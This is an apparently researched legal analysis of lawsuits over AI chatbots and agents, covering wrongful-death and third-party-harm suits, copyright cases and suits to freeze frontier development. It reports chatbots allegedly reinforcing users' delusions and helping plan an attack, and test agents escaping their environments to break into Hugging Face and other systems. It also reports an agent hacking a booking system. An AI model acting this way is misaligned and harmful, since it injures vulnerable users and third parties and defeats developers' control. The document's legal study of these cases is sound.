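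### Product changes after the suits

Character Technologies and OpenAI have changed their products since the first cases. The evidence that lawsuits caused the changes is stronger for some changes than for others.

| Change | Date | Evidence of a link to litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI publicizes a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline, and new protections for minors | October 2024 | The company announced them on the day Garcia sued, but described work already under way |
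| OpenAI describes plans for better safeguards in a crisis | August 26, 2025 | It published the post on the day the Raines sued |
| OpenAI adds parental controls and alerts to parents about a teenager in distress | September 2025 | It announced them a week after *Raine*; Claims Journal places them "in the wake of the suit" |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | November 2025 | Garcia and other families were suing, but the company cited news reports and regulators' questions |
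| OpenAI estimates users' ages and restricts content for likely minors | Announced September 2025, widely introduced January 2026 | It announced the plan on the day Adam's father testified to the Senate |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | Timing only; the company said that just 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day |

The parental controls have the strongest link to the lawsuits, because they respond directly to what the Raines alleged and came within weeks of their suit. The link is much weaker for the retirement of GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the suits. OpenAI had already tried to retire it in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but brought it back for paying customers who missed it. Companies also sometimes fix such problems without a lawsuit. In April 2025, before any of these families had sued OpenAI, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made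 the model too sycophantic.

Other pressures arrived at about the same time. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, California passed SB 243 that month, and newspapers covered each new death at length. Some of that attention came from the lawsuits, which put the transcripts into the public record. Litigation probably sped up the changes for teenagers, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Internal emails and meeting notes could settle the question if plaintiffs obtain them and a court makes them public.

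Courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, because that would discourage repairs. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. The Raines may therefore be able to use the parental controls that OpenAI introduced five months after Adam died as evidence that the company could have built them earlier.

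## Who pays when a model's user or an AI agent harms someone else?

Most families suing over chatbots lost a relative who was using one. When a user kills or injures someone else, the victim's case is harder to win, even though the victim never agreed to the chatbot's terms and had no chance to read its warnings.

A person suing for negligence must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. American courts generally hold that people have no duty to control another adult's behavior or warn potential victims, but they make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot developer can argue that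 it has no therapist-patient relationship with its users.

Courts treat a defendant who helps create a danger differently from one who fails to prevent it. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to get there forced another car onto the median, and its driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station even though its listeners had done the reckless driving. Much of the argument in the chatbot cases is therefore about whether the chatbot contributed to the crime or merely didn't stop it.

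The harm must also have been foreseeable. After a 14-year-old shot three schoolmates dead in Paducah, Kentucky, the victims' parents sued companies whose violent games he had played and whose violent films he had watched. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *James v. Meow Media* (2002) because the companies could not have foreseen that he would respond by committing murder. A chatbot's developer may have more warning of what a user is planning than game makers had then, because it receives every message the user types.

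Even if the company was careless, the user's decision to commit a crime may break the chain of causation, as a suicide can. It usually doesn't if the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can still be liable when a burglar gets in.

A product liability claim avoids some of this. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, who have even less chance than buyers to discover a defect. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a defective product, a victim in California may not need to establish a separate duty of care. The victim would still have to show that the defect, not just the attacker, caused the harm.

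### The Soelberg and Adams suits

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Adams's estate sued in California state court that December, seeking damages and an order requiring safeguards in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in San Francisco on December 29. The state case is now part of the coordinated California proceeding.

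The two estates make the same types of claim about the same conversations. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. He refused on April 13, 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. He explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that what OpenAI knew about users harming themselves may differ from what it knew about users harming others. He also rejected OpenAI's complaints of forum shopping and double recovery, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

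In this ruling, Seeborg decided only whether the federal case could go ahead alongside the state one, not whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother anything. Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied," which is accurate but could mislead.

His distinction between the two risks matters a good deal for Adams's estate. When OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, it also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is

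0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.

Very few of them will attack anyone, so the figure is weak evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen a killing. It also came out nearly three months after the deaths. The estate's better evidence is probably in the transcripts, if they show that Soelberg called his mother an enemy and the chatbot agreed.

OpenAI had a practical reason to want one case delayed. If either estate proves that GPT-4o was defective, the other may be able to hold the company to that finding, but a loss by one estate would not normally bind the other.

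If Adams's estate wins under California law, the jury can divide the fault between OpenAI and Soelberg. A defendant found partly at fault can generally be made to pay all of the economic losses, but only its own share of noneconomic ones, such as the loss of a mother's companionship. Suppose the economic losses are $500,000, the noneconomic losses are $10 million, and the jury puts 20 percent of the fault on OpenAI. The company would owe

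$500,000 + 0.2 × $10,000,000 = $2.5 million

out of $10.5 million. The killer's estate would owe the rest and might not have it. Connecticut law could lead to a different split, and the court may have to decide which state's law applies.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026. By then, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about weapons and about the timing and location of an attack, according to Martin, in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation of the company.

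Joshi's complaint says that OpenAI "should have realized the combination of Ikner's inputs" would lead to mass casualties, as quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). That claim does not require a message in which Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, announced his plan. The complaint also calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition "a substantial factor in causing the harm," CyberScoop reported. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

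Florida's general rule on duty is fairly good for Joshi. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people in it. To decide whether a duty exists, a court asks only whether the general kind of danger was foreseeable. The jury weighs most of the particulars later, when it considers causation. OpenAI has the better precedent on warnings. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a patient's victim, and OpenAI can argue that a software company should not have a greater duty than a psychiatrist. But Joshi can argue that ChatGPT should have declined to answer, which would not have required OpenAI to warn anyone.

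The weak point in her case may be causation. The jury would have to find that the chatbot's answers made a real difference to what Ikner did, but he was a student at the university and could easily have learned on his own when the campus was busy.

Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The closest precedent for her is probably *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. That publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI won't concede that, so Joshi is better off if the court treats the answers as the output of a badly designed product rather than as published advice.

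The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion yet. A survivor of the shooting has since filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In 2005, Congress shielded gun makers from most suits over their customers' crimes, but it has given AI developers no such immunity. Developers may also owe more per case in Florida than in California. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court did not let a negligent store and its landlord shift part of the damages to the man who had shot a customer. The legislature has since changed that rule for property owners, though apparently not for sellers of products. If the old rule applies to OpenAI, the company could owe the full damages.

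### An account locked by court order

A woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco as Jane Doe could ask the court to protect her before anything worse happened. She alleges that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her, produced false clinical reports that he sent to her family, friends and colleagues, and encouraged him to send her death threats. He had been arrested in January 2026 on four felony counts, found incompetent to stand trial, and released from a mental health facility.

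On April 13, 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a May 6 hearing on a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also gave the company four days to hand over the chat logs to Doe's lawyers.

Here a court directly controlled who could use a model, within days of the complaint. Kahn could act before deciding whether OpenAI was liable, because a temporary restraining order depends mainly on the risk of harm in the meantime and on whether the plaintiff has a plausible case. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, the day before Doe sued, so the order's practical effect was to prevent the company from restoring it.

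Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but that an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. She also alleges that she sent the company a notice of abuse and that it took no action. If she proves this, OpenAI can't easily argue, as it does in Florida, that it could not have known. The risk of creating such evidence gives companies a reason to monitor users less closely, though a company that stopped monitoring would invite the argument that it should have known.

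The order covered only one account, so it could not stop the man from using another company's chatbot or downloading an open-weight model. A judge also can't issue such an order until someone identifies a dangerous user.

### Harm that no user intended

The people in these three cases chose to act. But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, had broken into the computers of organizations that no one had told them to attack.

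OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI later added that the agents had also reached accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had checked 141,006 test runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500, according to a law firm's briefing, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30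 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

All of this happened during testing, with reduced safeguards or permissive settings, not in products customers were using. OpenAI then paused some of its training in August.

Hugging Face, the main victim, has not sued OpenAI, as far as is publicly known. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its agents did and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A company that works with the big laboratories may prefer a negotiated payment to a lawsuit. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported. The nonprofit may have trouble showing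 that it has a right to sue, because private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld the details, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. That reply helps OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but also suggests that it could have foreseen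 the danger.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each incident once, the maximum for 80 of them would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

Counting each consumer whom OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a far larger sum. Either way, Hugging Face would not receive the money.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work?

The obvious law for a break-in is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, and it lets victims sue for their losses. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered what those words mean when an AI agent is involved, in a case about shopping.

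Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025. A trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that the users' permission did not matter if Amazon had refused its own, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction.

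The court began with the word "whoever," which means a person or a company. The assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so the judges asked who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. The requests came from the user's browser, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. This is debatable, because Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions on where to go next. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

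The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. It expressly did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its own customers. Law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, says that a developer that does more of the work might cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one accessing Amazon.

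No customer was involved in the July intrusions, so if an agent is only a tool, the company that started the test looks like its user. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, compares the intrusions to the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted of hacking after a program he released in 1988 spread across the early internet. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have decided to do that. Masnick reports that, because of this difference, lawyers generally think the hacking law probably doesn't apply.

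Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more willing to see a case. They argue that testing a capable model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could be reckless under a clause covering a person who "recklessly causes damage." But the clause still requires the access to be intentional, and only the damage may be reckless. The statute also excludes victims' claims for negligent software design.

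### Negligence, strict liability and agency law

That leaves ordinary tort law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to require proof of negligence as long as they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Duty is less of a problem here than in the shooting case, because the harm doesn't depend on a third party's crime. The harder task for the plaintiff is to show what a careful laboratory would have done, since the industry's norms are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts need not always examine the model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can reasonably infer that someone was at fault, and perhaps can do the same when an agent is found on a stranger's server.

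The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge leak recover purely economic losses. When an agent copies a company's data, the company's losses are mostly investigators' fees and lost working time, so it would have to argue that the intrusion damaged its property or that an exception applies.

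Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether the company had been careful enough. Suppose that each of Anthropic's three incidents had cost its victim $2 million, for a total of $6 million, and that some precaution would have prevented all three. On the usual economic test, a company that skipped a $4 million precaution was negligent and owes the $6 million. If the precaution cost $9 million, skipping it was reasonable and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays $6 million in both cases, and nobody has to find out what the precaution would have cost, which outsiders can hardly know.

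Existing strict liability rules, however, fit these incidents badly. Product liability applies to products that a company has put on the market, and these were internal tests. It better fits an agent that a customer has bought. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that such an agent might be defective if it could take high-stakes actions without human approval. Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but they consider how common the activity is and how much it benefits the community, which is Calo's point about usefulness.

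Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the laboratories to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The comparison may be harsher than he intended, because a tiger's owner is strictly liable for the injuries the animal causes, even if the cage was securely locked.

A legislature could apply that rule to AI. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

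Under agency law, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, the victim would not need to prove that the developer had been careless. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and only a person can be an agent. The Ninth Circuit likewise described Perplexity's assistant as a tool.

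Even if a court accepted the analogy, it might hold the wrong defendant liable. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user gave the instruction and stood to benefit, so he looks more like the employer than the developer does. In the July tests, by contrast, the laboratory was both user and developer, so agency law would add little to a direct claim against it, except that the plaintiff would not have to prove its staff were careless.

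## What have copyright suits changed about how models are trained?

Copyright suits concern how a model is trained, while the suits over suicides, shootings and break-ins concern what a model did once it was running. To train a language model, a company copies millions of books, articles and web pages onto its own computers, and the Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. Without permission or a defense, the company has infringed before any customer uses the model. Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counted more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports that plaintiffs filed eight more copyright suits that month.

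The companies' main defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Under the Copyright Act, courts must weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative," meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The second factor favors novelists over compilers of facts. The third tends to count against AI developers, who copy whole works, though a court can excuse that if the purpose requires it. Courts have no formula for combining the factors, but the first and fourth usually decide the case.

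### Bought books and pirated books

Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from online pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, analyzed the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately (Goodwin, *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models*, 2025). He held that training was fair use because the model learned from the books in order to write something different. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their work. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one.

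Judge Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic meant to keep the files "forever" for "general purpose" use, including those it decided not to train on, according to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026). Alsup wrote that "piracy of otherwise available copies is inherently, irredeemably infringing," even if the company immediately uses the copies for training and then discards them. Buying the same book later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. Liability therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained a book, not on what the model learned from it.

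### The arithmetic of the settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies and the resulting damages, possibly including damages for willful infringement, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup’s Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025). In July 2025 he certified a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and the verdict binds them all. The class covered owners of books in two of the pirate libraries who had registered their copyrights in time.

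Copyright owners who register in time don't have to prove that they lost any money. They can choose statutory damages, which normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed and go up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. With about 500,000 works in the class, the lowest normal award and the highest possible one were

500,000 × $750 = $375 million

500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion.

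Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, agreed to pay

500,000 × $3,000 = $1.5 billion,

which is four times the first figure and 2 percent of the second.

That looks like a reasonable price for avoiding the trial. Suppose Anthropic was certain to lose and the jury would choose either $750 or $150,000 a book. A 1.5 percent chance of the higher figure would already make the expected award

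0.985 × $375 million + 0.015 × $75 billion ≈ $1.5 billion.

A real jury could have chosen any amount in between, and a judge can cut an excessive award. But the company faced a single trial, so it could not count on good and bad verdicts averaging out. It would also normally have had to post a bond or other security to stop the winners from collecting during an appeal.

The pressure came from the combination of a class action and fixed damages. Three authors suing over one book each could have won at most $450,000 in total. If every author had needed to prove lost sales, Alsup would have had trouble certifying a class, because the evidence would have differed from book to book. People injured by a chatbot have neither advantage, because no statute fixes damages for their injuries, each must prove causation separately, and courts rarely certify personal injury classes.

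Alsup refused to let Anthropic appeal early, according to Mondaq's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. The parties announced a settlement in August 2025. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the $1.5 billion settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The final list had just over 482,000 books, and owners have filed claims for about 91 percent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Two law firms excluded from the attorneys' fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

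Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain or withdraw any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it does not license future training. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of fair use.

### Meta and the missing evidence

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he called the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. He had not certified a class, so the ruling binds only those authors.

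Chhabria's reasoning favors AI companies much less than his result does. He thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copied a sentence, and that in many cases this would make unlicensed training illegal. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces competitors. The comparison seems weak, because a model can produce books much faster and in much greater numbers than schoolchildren can. But whether those books reduce a particular author's sales is a factual question, and nobody has yet proved in court that they do.

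Chhabria also treated downloading as part of training, so he did not hold the pirate libraries against Meta, whereas Alsup had held them against Anthropic. He seems less sure of this now. In July 2026 he refused to let the authors appeal the question early, but he called it difficult and said that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point," according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He expected the question to reach the Ninth Circuit soon, after a final judgment in one of the Meta cases.

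The authors still have a claim that Meta distributed their books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others. Meta says that uploading was an inherent part of the protocol, so the fair use defense covers it too. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* reports an earlier finding in the litigation that a Meta engineer had written a script to prevent some of the uploading, which makes that argument harder to defend. The first trial in the related cases, brought by the magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to start on May 3, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). A hearing on February 25 could narrow the case or end it before trial.

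### The first appeals court ruling

Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The ABA Journal reported that Westlaw would not license its material to a competitor. Ross instead got about 25,000 training memos from a contractor. The contractor's writers had based many of the memos' questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion.

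On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Ross Intelligence's use of Thomson Reuters's headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case," in which a would-be direct competitor used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross's software returned passages from existing court opinions and did not generate text.

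Chatbot developers can use that difference to distinguish the case, but it may not help them much where a chatbot answers questions that people used to take to a newspaper. Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners on this in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, because Westlaw's editors were told to follow the court's language closely. But of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute, the trial judge had limited the ruling to 2,243 whose wording clearly differed from the opinions they summarized.

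The trial judge had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, even if Thomson Reuters had never sold any, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Chhabria rejected this reasoning as circular, because developers owe license fees only if training without a license is illegal, which is the question before the court. Alsup rejected it too, but said only that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit a market for licensing their works for AI training. If other courts count such harm, AI developers will struggle to win the fourth factor.

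In early November Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question," Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. The court does not appear to have answered yet.

### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft together with about a dozen similar cases. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Justice Department supports the companies (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Stein had not ruled as of early December.

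Unlike the Bartz plaintiffs, the newspapers argue that the chatbots sometimes reproduce large parts of their articles, as Anderson Kill's *Artificial Intelligence and The Law* (2026) explains. Stein could accept that training is fair use and still find that some outputs infringe. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, similarly told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and repeating them in answers probably was not, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

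The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, Rijo reported. At $750 each, the minimum would be

10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion.

But the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and OpenAI can argue that each day's newspaper is a compilation. Ten years of a daily paper would then be about 3,650 works, and the minimum statutory damages would be about $2.7 million. The counting rule could affect the price of a settlement nearly as much as the ruling on fair use.

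### Changes in how companies get their data

Buying books is now safer than pirating them. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, which is a guess, 500,000 would cost $10 million, or 1/150 of what Anthropic paid to settle. The suits did not start this practice, since Anthropic was already buying and scanning books before Bartz sued. Authors get nothing from the sale of a used copy.

The timing of the licensing deals is also mixed evidence of the lawsuits' influence. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, before the Times sued, and with News Corp in 2024. Developers pay partly to reduce legal risk and partly for material a pirate library can't supply, such as current news. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $5,000 a book for three years of AI training, split evenly between author and publisher, so the $3,000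 a book in the Anthropic settlement was close to a market price. Each new deal also helps later plaintiffs argue that a licensing market exists and that unlicensed training harms it.

The clearest link between a lawsuit and a change in training comes from music. When Warner Music settled with the song-generator company Suno in November 2025, Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones. No maker of a frontier language model is known to have agreed to anything similar.

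The suits have also forced companies to account for what they trained on. In September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the history of every command typed on the servers it used for BitTorrent, Van der Sar reported. At another hearing that month, after Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me," according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A company that expects such orders has good reason to record where each file came from. It also has reason to keep its engineers from discussing piracy in writing, and outsiders can't easily tell which response companies have chosen.

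### Lawful data and dangerous models

None of these judges had to decide whether Claude, Llama or ChatGPT was dangerous. How a company obtained its training books doesn't determine whether its model is dangerous. A company that pays for every book can still train a model that helps someone attack a power grid. Copyright also doesn't protect facts or methods, so the publisher of a virology paper can't use it to stop a model from explaining the technique the paper describes.

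The plaintiffs mostly want payment or control over their work, and Anthropic could satisfy them without changing how Claude behaves. Copyright claims can make training more expensive, but how much more depends on how many works a company copied and how it got them. A small lab with a weak model and a large pirated library could owe more than a frontier developer that bought its books.

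## Can a court halt frontier AI development, or stop companies from slowing it together?

The copyright plaintiffs mostly want money, but the plaintiffs in two newer suits want a judge to control how fast companies build frontier models. Four nonprofits have asked a California court to halt development, while four chatbot subscribers have asked a federal court to stop the companies from agreeing to slow it down. Both groups rely on public statements by some of the same executives.

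### The request for a freeze

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an injunction to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, only an injunction or the return of money the defendant took, so this case is almost entirely about the injunction.

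Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law, and for most of the five it is hard to say which:

| Practice | Law it might break | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) | Public nuisance | No statute forbids it |
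| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Public nuisance | No statute forbids it, and experts disagree on what the terms mean |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Public nuisance | SB 53 requires companies to disclose such risks but sets no limit on them |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Computer crime laws, trespass, public nuisance | The crime laws mostly require a person who acts knowingly |
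| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Public nuisance | The known escapes did little physical damage |

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or obstructs the use of property for a considerable number of people. Courts have interpreted this broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The nonprofits can argue that AI companies also know the danger and sell their products anyway. But the worst harms they describe have not happened, whereas the lead paint was already on the walls of people's houses.

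California's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that the legislature protects a practice from the state's Unfair Competition Law only by actually permitting it or by barring the suit. SB 53 doesn't seem to do either for the training of frontier models. That weakens the defense the companies will raise, that they can't be breaking the law by doing something no statute forbids.

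### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under the Unfair Competition Law. Voters then required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from each company's models, ABC News reported. The nonprofit suing over the Hugging Face intrusion may also have difficulty meeting the loss requirement.

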